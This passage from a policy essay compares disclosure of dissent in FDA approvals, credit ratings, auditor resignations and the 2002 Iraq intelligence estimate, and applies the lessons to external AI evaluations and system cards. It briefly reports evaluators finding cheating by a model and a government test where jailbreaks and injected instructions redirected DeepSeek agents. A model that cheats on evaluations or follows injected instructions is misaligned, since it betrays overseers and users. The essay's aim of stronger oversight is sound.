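Published results have nonetheless become more accurate, at least for antidepressants. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Published articles agreed with the FDA on all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones, compared with about a tenth of the negative trials for the older drugs. The articles exaggerated the average effect by 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs.

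Registration probably contributed to this, but the study cannot separate its effect from that of other changes. The newer trials were also about three times as large, for example, which may have made them harder to leave unpublished. Five of the eight negative trials that no article reported accurately tested one drug, vilazodone. A doctor searching the journals for it would have found two trials from before its approval, both positive, and nothing about the five that failed.

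### Rejection letters and companies' announcements

When the FDA decides it cannot approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. For a long time, the FDA treated these letters as confidential and let companies decide what to disclose.

Lurie and colleagues (2015), who worked at the FDA and could read the letters, compared 61 of them with the companies' press releases. The press releases reflected only 93 of the FDA's 687 reasons, about 14%, according to *An Incomplete Response*, a guest column in Life Science Leader by a campaigner for the letters' release. For 11 of the letters, the company issued no press release.

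The FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) notes that companies' press releases left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy. Seven of the letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned this. The 14% figure is therefore not low mainly because companies left out minor complaints about manufacturing, which a press release doesn't have to repeat.

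Companies disclose even less when the FDA finds an application too deficient to review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 of the letters the FDA sends in these cases. Companies had disclosed the existence of 16, and 5% of the reasons in them.

In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing the rejection letters, but companies objected and the agency did not act. Scott Gottlieb, who later ran the FDA, also decided against publishing them. He wrote afterwards that the obstacle was the staff time needed to redact the letters, never the industry's objections.

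In July 2025, the FDA put about 200 letters in one public database. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, readers could previously find them only by looking up each drug's review documents. In September, the FDA posted 89 letters about drugs it had not approved and promised to release new ones promptly. It would remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and private personal information, but keep the companies' names.

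Some companies adapted quickly. When the FDA rejected a drug from Disc in February 2026, Disc published the rejection letter with its own announcement, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* (2026). Readers could compare the two immediately. The risk of shareholder lawsuits also gives companies a financial reason to be accurate, so the FDA doesn't have to police every press release itself. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, warns that investors may cite differences between a letter and a company's statements when they sue.

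The policy has been unstable, though. On 20 April 2026, a law firm petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. FDA Law Blog's *CRL Release Update* (2026) explains that the FDA had been choosing the redactions without consulting companies, and that the firm asked for notice and a chance to respond before publication. The request is reasonable because a company may recognise a trade secret that the FDA would miss. Besides the FDA's criticism, a letter can also reveal that the company had applied for approval. The law firm Hogan Lovells found roughly two dozen cases in which the public first learned of the application from the letter.

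The FDA stopped releasing letters that month. Fierce Biotech (2026) reported that the agency posted 14 more on 10 July, days after confirming the pause, and that the commissioner, Marty Makary, had asked Congress to explicitly allow such releases. BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026) reported that the government planned to propose a rule in October. But Makary has since left, and Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026) reported that the releases appeared to have stopped again by 12 November. A promise from an agency's leaders is evidently a weak basis for publishing criticism that companies would rather keep private.

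### Dissent in the files of approved drugs

The FDA has less discretion when it approves a drug. Under section 355(l) of the U.S. Code's *Title 21*, which Congress added in 2007, it has to publish the main documents behind an approval. They include a summary review, which must:

- give the conclusions of all the reviewing disciplines, such as medicine and statistics
- note any critical issues and any disagreements, both with the company and within the review team
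- describe how the FDA resolved those disagreements
- explain why any reviewer did not concur with the conclusions

If the deciding officials disagree with the summary review, they must write a separate review. The law also forbids both managers and the reviewer to alter a scientific review once it is final. The FDA must publish the summary review within 48 hours of the approval unless it needs redaction. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it must publish the full file within 30 days.

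No rule on AI comes close to these rules for drug approval. Managers can overrule a statistician, but they can't rewrite the statistician's review, and they have to publish an account of the disagreement. This duty applies to every approval, so a file with no recorded dissent is some evidence that there was none. When a system card mentions no disagreement, readers can't tell whether there was none or the developer left it out.

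The rule has gaps. It sets no standard for a good explanation, so "how they were resolved" might amount to a statement that the director decided. The FDA can still redact trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Publication comes too late to influence the decision. The rule also covers only approvals. If a reviewer disagrees with the FDA's rejection of a drug, the letter to the company will not show it, because the letter gives the agency's position.

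The European Medicines Agency relies on a committee of experts nominated by EU member states. The committee must try to reach a consensus. If it fails, its opinion must include the majority's position and any divergent positions, with the reasons for them, and the agency attaches the divergent positions to its published assessment report. The agency must also publish its reasons for refusing a drug, as Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) pointed out when the FDA still kept its own reasons secret.

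European dissenters are voting members of the committee, while an American reviewer is an employee whose superiors make the decision. The European format therefore makes it easier to see how much support a decision had, such as whether a drug passed by two votes or had a single objector. The American files are better for understanding a technical objection, because they contain the dissenting reviewer's whole analysis instead of a short statement.

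### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, shows how these procedures work when the disagreement is serious. In March 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. It then analysed more data and found that in one trial, patients on the high dose declined 22% less than patients on placebo. In the other, which had the same design, the high dose did not help. Biogen argued that the first result was sound, said it could explain the second, and applied for approval.

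The FDA's staff disagreed about how to weigh a positive trial against a failed one. The clinical side found the positive trial very persuasive. The statistical reviewer thought the failed trial counted heavily against it and that the evidence as a whole did not show a benefit.

The public learned of this in November 2020, seven months before the decision, because the FDA consulted a committee of outside experts and published the briefing papers. The main paper, which Biogen and the FDA had written together, was mostly favourable, and the statistician's review was in an appendix. The committee sided with the statistician. When asked whether the positive trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked, ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

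The FDA approved aducanumab anyway on 7 June 2021 and required Biogen to run another trial. It granted accelerated approval because the drug removes amyloid plaques from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the committee about this argument, and three members resigned after the approval.

Later that month the FDA published its file, including the statistical review and the memos of the officials who had overruled it. The file showed that the head of the statistics office had also opposed accelerated approval. Outsiders could therefore see who had objected and why, and how the leadership had responded. They could also see that the leadership had largely avoided the statisticians' argument that the trials did not show that patients benefited, replying that it could approve the drug without settling that question.

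The dissent did not stop the approval, but it gave other decision-makers more information. The European committee recommended refusing the drug in December 2021. In April 2022, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Both would probably have had doubts without the dissent, since the conflicting trial results were public. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug.

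A congressional investigation concluded in December 2022 that the FDA and Biogen had collaborated inappropriately on the joint briefing paper for aducanumab, and that the paper did not adequately represent the different views within the FDA. System cards also contain joint texts, such as the paragraph Apollo co-wrote for Claude Opus 4.6 and the passages that METR drafts and Anthropic can edit. Readers could check the aducanumab paper against the statistician's own review, but they have no separate account from Apollo to check its paragraph against.

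### How far the comparison with AI holds

The FDA has two powers that most AI evaluators lack. It gets the data, and it can refuse approval.

The first power made the antidepressant study possible. Nobody outside an AI company has a complete list of the tests that it or its evaluators ran on a model, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of unfavourable results reached the system card. The nearest equivalent is METR's comparison of the private and public versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, but it covered one document and needed Anthropic's agreement. FDA statisticians can also reanalyse a company's raw data, while METR has sometimes had to rely on scores that the developer calculated.

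Because the FDA can refuse approval, a drug company has to deal with its objections. If the FDA wants another trial, the company has to run one or give up selling the drug in the US. An AI developer can release a model despite an external evaluator's objections. Publishing objections therefore matters more for AI than for drugs. An FDA reviewer can help keep a bad drug off the market even if their doubts stay secret, but an evaluator who can't publish has little influence unless they persuade the developer.

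Evaluators have more in common with the investigators in company-sponsored trials, who also depend on the company for access and work under its terms. Restrictions on publishing remained common in those trials long after journals had advised against them, even though journals had some leverage because companies wanted the prestige of publishing in them. Editors have no such leverage over a system card, which the developer publishes on its own website.

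Disputed results are often easier to recheck in AI than in medicine. Repeating a disputed drug trial can take years, and patients bear the risk. An evaluator could often rerun a disputed AI test within days if the developer allowed it, as Apollo eventually did with Claude Opus 4. Developers therefore have less excuse for leaving a factual disagreement unresolved.

AI models also change faster than drugs. An approved drug stays the same for decades, so its file remains useful even if it is published a month late. METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic was already behind the company's newest model when it was published. An AI version of the FDA's file would have to be published with the model and updated whenever the model or its safeguards changed.

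Government bodies might gain some of the FDA's powers, for example if Congress passes the MONITOR Act. If Congress also wants the public to see the disagreements, it would be safer to require disclosure by law, as it did for approved drugs, than to leave the decision to the agency, as it did for rejected ones.

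## Credit ratings and company audits

A company that wants to borrow money can choose who assesses it, whereas a US drug company cannot take a rejected application to a more lenient regulator. A company or government that sells bonds (the issuer) usually pays a credit rating agency such as Fitch, Moody's or S&P for an opinion on how likely it is to repay. Investors rely on these ratings, which run down from AAA for the safest bonds. *Credit Ratings Disclosure* (2009), a proposal from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reported that agencies that charge issuers had produced 98% of the outstanding ratings from registered agencies.

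Credit rating agencies have a reason to please issuers, much as AI evaluators have a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Auditors are also paid by the companies whose accounts they check. But when an auditor stops working for a listed US company, the company has to explain what happened, and the auditor states publicly whether it agrees with the explanation.

### From private indication to published rating

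An issuer can talk to several agencies before it hires one. *The Credit Rating Process*, from the California State Treasurer's Office, advises public borrowers that such meetings may help them understand each agency's criteria and fees. An issuer can also ask for a preliminary rating, a private indication of the likely result. If one agency indicates BBB and another the higher grade of A, the issuer can hire the second, a practice called ratings shopping.

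Fitch Ratings' *The Rating Process* (2023) describes how the agency rates an issuer that has hired it. Two analysts study the issuer, usually meet its managers, and recommend a rating to a committee of five to nine voting members. The committee decides by consensus. A member who can't accept the consensus must start an internal appeal, which sends the case to another committee with at least two new members. Fitch records individual votes and views only if a member appeals. It does not list dissent among the contents of its published commentary, so investors probably can't tell a unanimous A rating from a contested one.

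The issuer then sees a draft of the commentary and can point out factual errors and confidential information, but Fitch keeps full editorial control. An issuer that dislikes the rating can request an appeal, which Fitch grants only if the issuer has relevant new information. If the appeal changes the rating, Fitch discloses the change but not the original decision, so readers can guess that the rating went up but not by how much.

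Some agencies also let a new client stop publication. IIRA, an agency based in Bahrain, needs the client's consent to publish a first rating but not later ones. An explainer on the website illuminem describes the same distinction as common practice. An unfavourable opinion can therefore disappear at several points:

| Stage | What the issuer can do | What investors learn |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary rating | Hire a different agency | Usually nothing about the rating |
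| Draft commentary | Correct facts and flag confidential information | The agency's final text |
| Appeal | Supply new information | At Fitch, that an appeal changed the rating, but not the original rating |
| First publication | Refuse consent, at some agencies | Nothing |
| Later ratings | Ask the agency to withdraw the rating | At Fitch, the last rating and the reason for withdrawal |

The issuer has the most power before the public knows that an agency is involved. METR's early 2026 pilot similarly let a company leave without the public knowing, except that the company could do so after reading a full private report.

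### Rules on notice, payment and unsolicited ratings

EU rules give the issuer at least one full working day's notice of a rating and the main reasons for it, so that it can point out factual errors. The issuer can't veto the rating, and a day or so leaves little time for lobbying.

An agency may also publish an unsolicited rating, which nobody hired it to produce. In the EU, it must state prominently whether the issuer took part in the rating process and whether the agency had access to the accounts and other internal documents. Investors can therefore see when a rating is based only on public information.

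EU credit rating agencies must also list on their websites every issuer or bond submitted to them for an initial review or preliminary rating, even if the issuer never hires them for a final one. This makes it much harder for an issuer to drop an agency unnoticed, though the list doesn't include the agency's opinion. The regulation exempts private ratings that an issuer orders for itself and does not intend to distribute (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024). An issuer could perhaps use this exemption to get an early opinion without appearing on the list.

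The US relies more on disclosing conflicts of interest. The SEC's Rule 17g-5 lets agencies take issuers' money if they disclose and manage the conflict, but bans some other arrangements. For example, an agency may not rate a security that it helped to design, or an issuer that provides at least 10% of the agency's revenue. The people who decide a rating may not negotiate the fee. The SEC has also given rival agencies access to the data behind structured products, which are securities built from bundles of debts, so that agencies the issuer didn't hire, including any it rejected, can publish their own ratings.

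Rule 17g-7 requires a standard form with every published rating. According to eCFR's *Disclosure requirements*, a regularly updated online copy of the rule, the agency must disclose:

- whether the issuer paid for the rating, and whether whoever paid also bought other services
- any limits on the documents the agency could see
- the five assumptions that would affect the rating most if they were wrong

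The last item would be especially useful in AI developers' risk reports, because METR had to work out for itself which claims Anthropic's conclusions depended on. But a rating agency has to provide the form only when it publishes something, including a preliminary rating. It doesn't have to provide one when it privately tells an issuer what rating to expect and the issuer goes to a competitor instead.

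### The failed proposal to disclose preliminary ratings

In 2009, the SEC proposed to close this gap. An issuer that used a rating to sell registered securities would have had to disclose every preliminary rating it had obtained from other agencies and any final ratings it had chosen not to use. The SEC defined "preliminary" broadly enough to include a range of ratings or a spoken hint.

The proposal had one large exception. Issuers would not have had to disclose preliminary ratings from the agency they eventually hired, because the SEC feared that disclosure would discourage useful discussions. If that agency had first indicated BBB and then raised its rating to A to keep the customer, investors would not have found out.

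The SEC never adopted the rule, and its archive has no final version. It had also failed to act on a 1994 proposal to make issuers disclose their ratings in prospectuses, the documents that describe securities to buyers. Opponents of that proposal argued that disclosure would be costly and might make investors rely on ratings even more.

In 2010, Congress probably made the 2009 proposal harder to rescue by repealing a rule that had let issuers quote ratings in a prospectus without the agencies' consent. Agencies that consented would now count as experts and could be liable for inaccurate ratings. Treasury & Risk's *Raters strike before ink is dry* (2010) reports that the agencies quickly refused to let issuers quote their ratings. A similar law on AI could backfire. If evaluators became liable for findings that appear in a system card, some might refuse to let developers quote them, and readers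 would have only the developer's account.

### Evidence on inflated and split ratings

Ratings shopping is difficult to study directly because the rejected opinions are private. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) instead uses a sample of 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of loans or bonds divided into slices, to study how one leading agency departed from its own model. The safest slices get paid first and usually have an AAA rating. Issuers want these slices to be large because investors accept lower returns on them.

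Griffin and Tang compared the share of each CDO that the agency rated AAA with the share its model supported. The agency often rated a larger share AAA than the model supported, and these adjustments tended to be largest where the model supported the smallest share. CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for AA, the next grade down.

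An agency may have good reasons to overrule a model, and the study cannot show what the agency's analysts were thinking. But if the adjustments had reflected better information, those CDOs should not have done worse.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, then tested whether the inflation came from shopping, in which issuers drop whichever agency is stricter. Slices rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than slices rated AAA by only one, although they should have been safer if shopping were the explanation. The agencies also adjusted their ratings upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This suggests that they lowered their standards to win business, which the researchers call catering.

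Disclosing rejected ratings does little to prevent catering, because an agency that caters never gives the unfavourable opinion. AI evaluators that soften their findings to keep a developer's cooperation would cause the same problem, and giving them the right to publish without the developer's veto wouldn't solve it. Agreement between two evaluators is also less reassuring if they compete for the same customers.

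Agencies sometimes rate the same bond differently, which is known as a split rating. In *Split bond ratings and rating migration*, Livingston, Naranjo and Zhou (2008) found that bonds whose initial ratings differed by one notch, the smallest step on the scale, were about three percentage points more likely than other bonds to have a rating change within a year. For larger splits, the difference was about six points. After four years, the two ratings had converged for only about 30% of the split-rated bonds.

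A split rating is therefore useful even to an investor who can't tell which agency is right, because it is a sign that the bond is hard to judge. The effect is modest, though. Most splits lasted for years, so investors could not expect the agencies to resolve them soon.

Reforms since the financial crisis have made ratings easier to check but have mostly left issuers in charge of choosing the agency. US agencies must now publish their rating histories, usually within a year of each change if the issuer paid, so outsiders can compare ratings with later defaults. In 2012, SEC staff studied whether someone other than the issuer should assign agencies to structured products. They recommended a roundtable, according to the law firm Orrick. The EU makes issuers of some complex securities change agencies every four years, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2009/1060*. Rotation stops an agency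 from depending on one customer indefinitely, but it also makes changes routine, so investors learn less when an issuer switches.

### The four kinds of audit opinion

An auditor checks whether a company's accounts follow accounting rules and are free of material errors, meaning errors that could affect readers' decisions. It then gives one of four opinions:

| Opinion | What the auditor concludes | Closest AI example |
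|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all material respects | An evaluator agrees with the developer without significant reservations |
| Qualified | They are fair except for a stated error, or a part the auditor could not check | An evaluator agrees except on one claim |
| Adverse | Errors are so widespread that the accounts as a whole are not fair | Apollo's advice against deploying the early version of Claude Opus 4 |
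| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence and gives no opinion | Apollo's decision not to assess Claude Opus 4.6 |

The scale clearly distinguishes a bad result from a lack of evidence. A disclaimer is also hard to mistake for a pass.

An auditor's opinion on a company's accounts can't express everything METR's severity grades can. In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. An auditor who found a company's evidence inadequate but found enough elsewhere would give an unqualified opinion. But large listed US companies also get a separate opinion on their internal controls, the procedures meant to keep the accounts accurate. A company can therefore have an unqualified opinion on its accounts and an adverse one on its controls, which is closer to METR's distinction between a correct conclusion and an unreliable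 way of reaching it.

The SEC generally doesn't accept a listed company's accounts if the auditor has given a qualified or adverse opinion or declined to give one. Companies therefore usually correct their accounts or satisfy the auditor first, and almost all published opinions are favourable. As a result, the most revealing disagreements often come out when an auditor leaves.

### What a company must disclose when its auditor leaves

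A listed US company must report a change of auditor within four business days under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events. Item 304 of the SEC's Regulation S-K sets out what it must disclose, including:

- whether the auditor resigned or the company dismissed it
- any qualified, adverse or disclaimed opinion in the past two years
- any disagreement in the past two fiscal years or since about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit, if the auditor would have mentioned it in its report had the company not resolved it
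- certain warnings from the auditor, such as that it can no longer rely on what managers tell it
- whether the company had asked the new auditor in advance how it would treat a particular transaction or what opinion it might give

The rule on disagreements covers even those that the company resolved to the auditor's satisfaction. A difference of opinion counts even if the two sides never argued about it. But an early difference doesn't count if it arose from incomplete facts and further information settled it. A similar rule for AI would require developers to disclose a serious dispute over a draft system card, but not every misunderstanding.

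The last item targets companies that look for an auditor who will approve what the previous one wouldn't. It is the audit equivalent of the ratings disclosure that the SEC proposed but never adopted.

The company must also give its account to the former auditor and ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees and, if not, where it disagrees. The company must file this letter publicly and cannot edit it. The letter may be only a few sentences long and doesn't reveal confidential working papers, so it is an easy way to catch a misleading summary. System cards have no equivalent, so OpenAI could summarise METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol without publishing METR's view on whether the summary was fair.

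### EY's resignation from Supermicro

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) makes servers for AI. The accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) raised concerns about Supermicro's governance and internal controls in July 2024, during its first audit of the company. Supermicro's board set up a special committee to investigate, but EY resigned on 24 October, before the committee finished.

Supermicro filed its Form 8-K on 30 October. Moomoo's *Super Micro Computer* (2024), an automated summary of the filing, reports that EY could no longer rely on statements from management or the board's audit committee, and was unwilling to be associated with the accounts. This wording closely follows one of the warnings in Item 304, so specialists would have recognised how serious it was. Supermicro disagreed with EY's decision to resign, noted that the investigation was continuing, and said it did not expect to correct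 earlier accounts. Its shares fell by about a third, according to the Associated Press' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*.

Readers could still misunderstand who had said what. Tech Monitor attributed parts of the filing to EY, although Supermicro had written it and EY's own words were in its letter. An investor posting as Money Thrill quoted EY as agreeing with the first eight paragraphs and having no basis to agree or disagree with the other statements. Auditors routinely write that they have no basis for an opinion on matters outside their knowledge, such as a company's plans. The financial news site Longport, however, reported that EY had agreed "only to certain parts", which sounds like a dispute over the rest. In its letter, EY confirmed Supermicro's account of the resignation without endorsing the company's optimism.

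Investors learned from the filing that new information had made EY lose trust in management, but not exactly what that information was. So they had to decide how much weight to give EY's judgement, as readers of METR's redacted November assessment did.

In December, Supermicro published the special committee's findings. The committee consisted of one director, who had joined the board in August to lead the investigation. Her lawyers and accountants had conducted 68 interviews and collected more than nine million documents. Supermicro's *Form 8-K* (2024) reports that the committee found no evidence of misconduct by management and did not think the facts supported EY's conclusions. It did find lapses, including that Supermicro had hired its former chief financial officer as a consultant without first telling EY, although he had resigned after an earlier accounting investigation. The committee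 recommended replacing the current chief financial officer.

The investigation had cost $18.6 million by February 2025, and Supermicro blamed EY for its late financial reports, according to Fortune (2025). That month, the new auditor, BDO, gave an unqualified opinion on the accounts and an adverse opinion on the company's internal controls. The accounts held up, as Supermicro had predicted, but EY had been right to worry about the controls.

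The committee had also examined 11 export transactions that EY had noted, and had seen no evidence that anyone at the company tried to get around export controls. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro over alleged export violations. Liang (2026), in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*, pointed out that the company was not a defendant and called it an apparent victim. The charges are a reason to treat the committee's reassurance about exports with some caution, although they do not show that EY had found the same conduct.

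### Uninvited evaluations of AI models

An external evaluator can also test a model without the developer's invitation, much as a rating agency can publish an unsolicited rating. In September 2025, CAISI published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with several American ones on 19 benchmarks. When evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

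CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to test the models because their weights were public, and no contract let DeepSeek veto or redact the results. Other researchers could download the same weights and check the work. But CAISI's results apply to the downloaded models and might not hold for DeepSeek's own app if the company adds safeguards there.

Fitch issues unsolicited ratings only where it has enough public information, and uninvited AI evaluators have a similar limit. They can test a closed model through its public interface, but they can't see its training data, the internal workings of its safeguards, or any more capable models the developer has not released. Uninvited evaluations are therefore useful for challenging claims about a released model but poorly suited to checking claims about a developer's internal practices.

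Evaluators that don't depend on the developer may still have other interests. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, and DeepSeek competes with American companies. That doesn't make CAISI's results on DeepSeek wrong, especially as outsiders can try to reproduce them, but readers should know about it. An evaluator can also choose which results to publish, and outsiders can't tell if it tested ten models and reported only on the worst.

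The EU's disclosure rule for unsolicited ratings would adapt well to these cases. An evaluator would state which version it tested, whether it had the weights or only public access, and whether the developer took part. Giving the developer a day's notice to correct factual errors would also be reasonable, though evaluators might need an exception for security flaws that they have to report privately first.

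### Where the comparisons break down

Company auditors work to shared standards. EY questioned whether Supermicro "demonstrates a commitment to integrity and ethical values", which is the first principle of a widely used framework for internal controls, so readers who knew the framework could tell what kind of failure EY meant. AI evaluators have no equivalent. Developers write their own capability thresholds and evaluators choose their own tests, so one evaluator might issue an "adverse opinion" where another would note a minor reservation. Illinois's audit duty partly avoids this problem by having each company audited against its own framework, but this lets companies set the standard.

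Without common scales, it is also hard to recognise a split opinion. An A and a BBB for the same bond clearly differ, but METR's and the UK AI Security Institute's findings about cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol are much harder to compare.

Rating agencies also get feedback that AI evaluators mostly lack. Bonds default often enough for researchers to learn which agencies were too generous. A prediction that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe can look correct for years even if the risk was far too high. Evaluators could be scored on narrower forecasts, such as whether a model will pass a particular test within six months, but doing well on those wouldn't prove they judge rare disasters well.

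A listed company needs an auditor. When EY resigned as Supermicro's auditor, the company could not file its annual report until another firm had audited the accounts, and it risked being delisted. In most places, an AI developer can release a model without an external evaluator, so an evaluator's resignation would harm the developer much less unless the public heard about it.

Companies have probably done little shopping for lenient evaluators so far because there are few to choose from. This could change quickly as six companies hire outside auditors under the White House Accord. A company could ask several firms how they would judge its safeguards and then hire the most lenient one. The deadlines announced so far do not require it to disclose that it asked the others.

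## Intelligence estimates and government audit reports

An auditor's letter about a client is often short enough for investors to read in a minute. US intelligence agencies and government auditors write much longer documents for legislators who may have only days to decide, so it matters whether an objection appears on page 1 or page 84.

The National Intelligence Estimate is the intelligence agencies' most authoritative document, a joint judgement on a question of national security. An agency that objects to part of the draft first tries to persuade the others. If it fails, it can add a dissent under its own name.

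### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, US senators who would soon vote on authorising war with Iraq asked for an estimate of its weapons programmes. Estimates typically take three to six months, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The agencies finished this one in about three weeks and approved it on 1 October, ten days before the vote. It was 92 pages long and began with a summary called the key judgments. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints the parts that the White House declassified in 2003, which contain four dissents:

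| Majority view | Who dissented | Dissenting view | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme | State Department | The evidence did not make a "compelling case" for this | End of the key judgments, with a pointer in the first paragraph |
| Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for enriching uranium | Energy Department and State Department | The tubes were probably for something else, most likely rockets in State's view | Energy's in brackets right after the claim; State's at the end of the key judgments |
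| Iraq was developing a drone that was probably meant to deliver biological weapons | Air Force intelligence | The drone's small size suggested that it was mainly for reconnaissance | In the key judgments, a few lines below the claim |
| Iraq was trying to buy uranium in Africa | State Department | The claims were "highly dubious" | An annex, about 60 pages after the claim |

Someone who read only the key judgments would have seen all of these dissents except the last. The uranium claim was not in the key judgments either, because the agencies did not consider it central.

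The uranium dissent ended up in the annex by accident. The State Department had written it for the nuclear section, but the staff assembling the estimate moved the discussion of the tubes to an annex, and the sentence about uranium went with it. The department's analysts edited their text again afterwards without noticing the move. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the dissent then disappeared from some later reports, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration.

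The phrase "most agencies" also hid how close the disagreement about the tubes was. The majority included two agencies that collect intelligence but do not analyse all the available sources. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the four agencies that do were evenly split, with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency on one side and Energy and State on the other. Energy had the government's nuclear experts. A count of agencies is therefore a poor guide to how much weight a dissent deserves, and readers can judge this better if they know which agencies dissented.

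The dissents did not cover the estimate's most prominent mistake. The agencies wrote, without qualification, that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" and listed this among their high-confidence judgments. Iraq turned out to have no such stockpiles. Two CIA analysts later told the committee that they would have preferred to begin the sentence with "we judge" or "we assess". That wording would have been more accurate, but it would have done little to warn readers that the claim might be wrong.

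An outside review might have helped. Estimates usually include a summary of outside experts' views, but the officials in charge skipped it to save time. One of them told the committee that outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus". He may have been right, since even the State Department did not dissent on chemical and biological weapons. Recording dissent can't expose an error that everyone shares, and METR could share Anthropic's errors because it relies on Anthropic's benchmark scores.

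### What the public version left out

The public could not read the estimate. On 4 October, the CIA published an unclassified white paper with very similar key judgments. Officials had started it in May for the White House and later reused the estimate's summary to save work and keep the two documents consistent. The CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002) nevertheless differed from the estimate in important ways:

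| Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|
| "We judge" that Iraq's biological weapons programme is active | The programme is active |
| "Although we have little specific information", Iraq probably has 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents | Iraq probably has "a few hundred" tons |
| The Energy Department thinks the tubes are probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some" specialists think the tubes are probably for conventional weapons |
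| Air Force intelligence disagrees about the drone and explains why | "Most analysts" believe the drone is probably for biological weapons |
| The State Department sees no compelling case that Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear programme | "Most analysts" think Iraq is rebuilding it |
| Iraq would probably attack the US homeland if it feared for the regime's survival, or possibly for revenge | Iraq can deliver biological weapons, "potentially against the US Homeland" |

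The official in charge told the committee that he removed "we" for stylistic reasons, because he didn't know whether the paper would appear under the agencies' name. His explanation is believable, but he could have kept the uncertainty without "we". A 1998 white paper on the same subject used "we" only once and still had phrases like "the evidence strongly suggests".

Officials also explained why they did not name the agencies that disagreed about the tubes. They said that if Iraq learned some American experts believed the tubes were for rockets, it could use that as a cover story. But the white paper mentioned conventional weapons anyway, which gave Iraq most of that story. It withheld the fact that would have helped readers most, that the doubters included the government's nuclear experts.

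The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that the head of the CIA and the official who oversaw the estimate could not tell the committee who had added the words about the homeland.

Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said that the changes "broke all in one direction", towards greater danger. He exaggerated slightly, because the words "most analysts" made the claim about the drone a little weaker. But checking the direction of the changes is a good test for any summary. If an author is only trying to save space, some claims should come out stronger and others weaker. When nearly all become more alarming, or more reassuring, as can happen in a system card, readers have reason to suspect more than careless editing.

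The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

### How many legislators read the estimate

All members of Congress could read the classified estimate, but most apparently did not. In 2007, The Hill asked current and former senators who had taken part in the vote whether they had read it. According to *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, 22 said they had read it in full, while the offices of 38 said the senators had not or could not recall. A former congressional intelligence staffer put the true number below 10.

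In 2004, the Washington Post reported that at most six senators and only a few House members read past the five-page summary, citing aides who guarded the document. The committee later said that no record existed of who had read it. Jackson, who quotes the Post's report in *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, suspects that the figure of 22 is inflated because senators would have been embarrassed to admit they hadn't read the document. The exact number is unknown, but every estimate is a small minority of the 100 senators.

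Senators who read the estimate reached different conclusions. Bob Graham found it "pocked with dissent" and voted against the war, while Pat Roberts came to believe that Iraq had the weapons. More readers might not have changed the result, but those who relied on the white paper could not weigh most of the dissents. A State Department analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the key judgments should have reflected "what was in the back of the book", because many people read only those judgments. The proposal for a front-page summary of disagreements in system cards is meant to address the same concern.

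### Rules on confidence, sources and alternatives

In 2004, Congress required regular checks on whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly. The agencies adopted common standards in 2007. In the current version, the ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence expects analysts to:

- describe how good and how credible their sources are
- state how likely an event is, using terms with fixed percentage ranges
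- explain the reasons for their uncertainty
- separate information from assumptions and judgments, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong
- assess plausible alternative explanations
- point out changes from earlier judgments
- bring significant differences between agencies to readers' attention

These rules address much of what went wrong in 2002, but the rule on disagreements is fairly weak. It does not specify where a dissent should appear, whether to name the agency behind it, or whether the majority must answer it. An analyst could apparently comply with a phrase like the white paper's "some believe".

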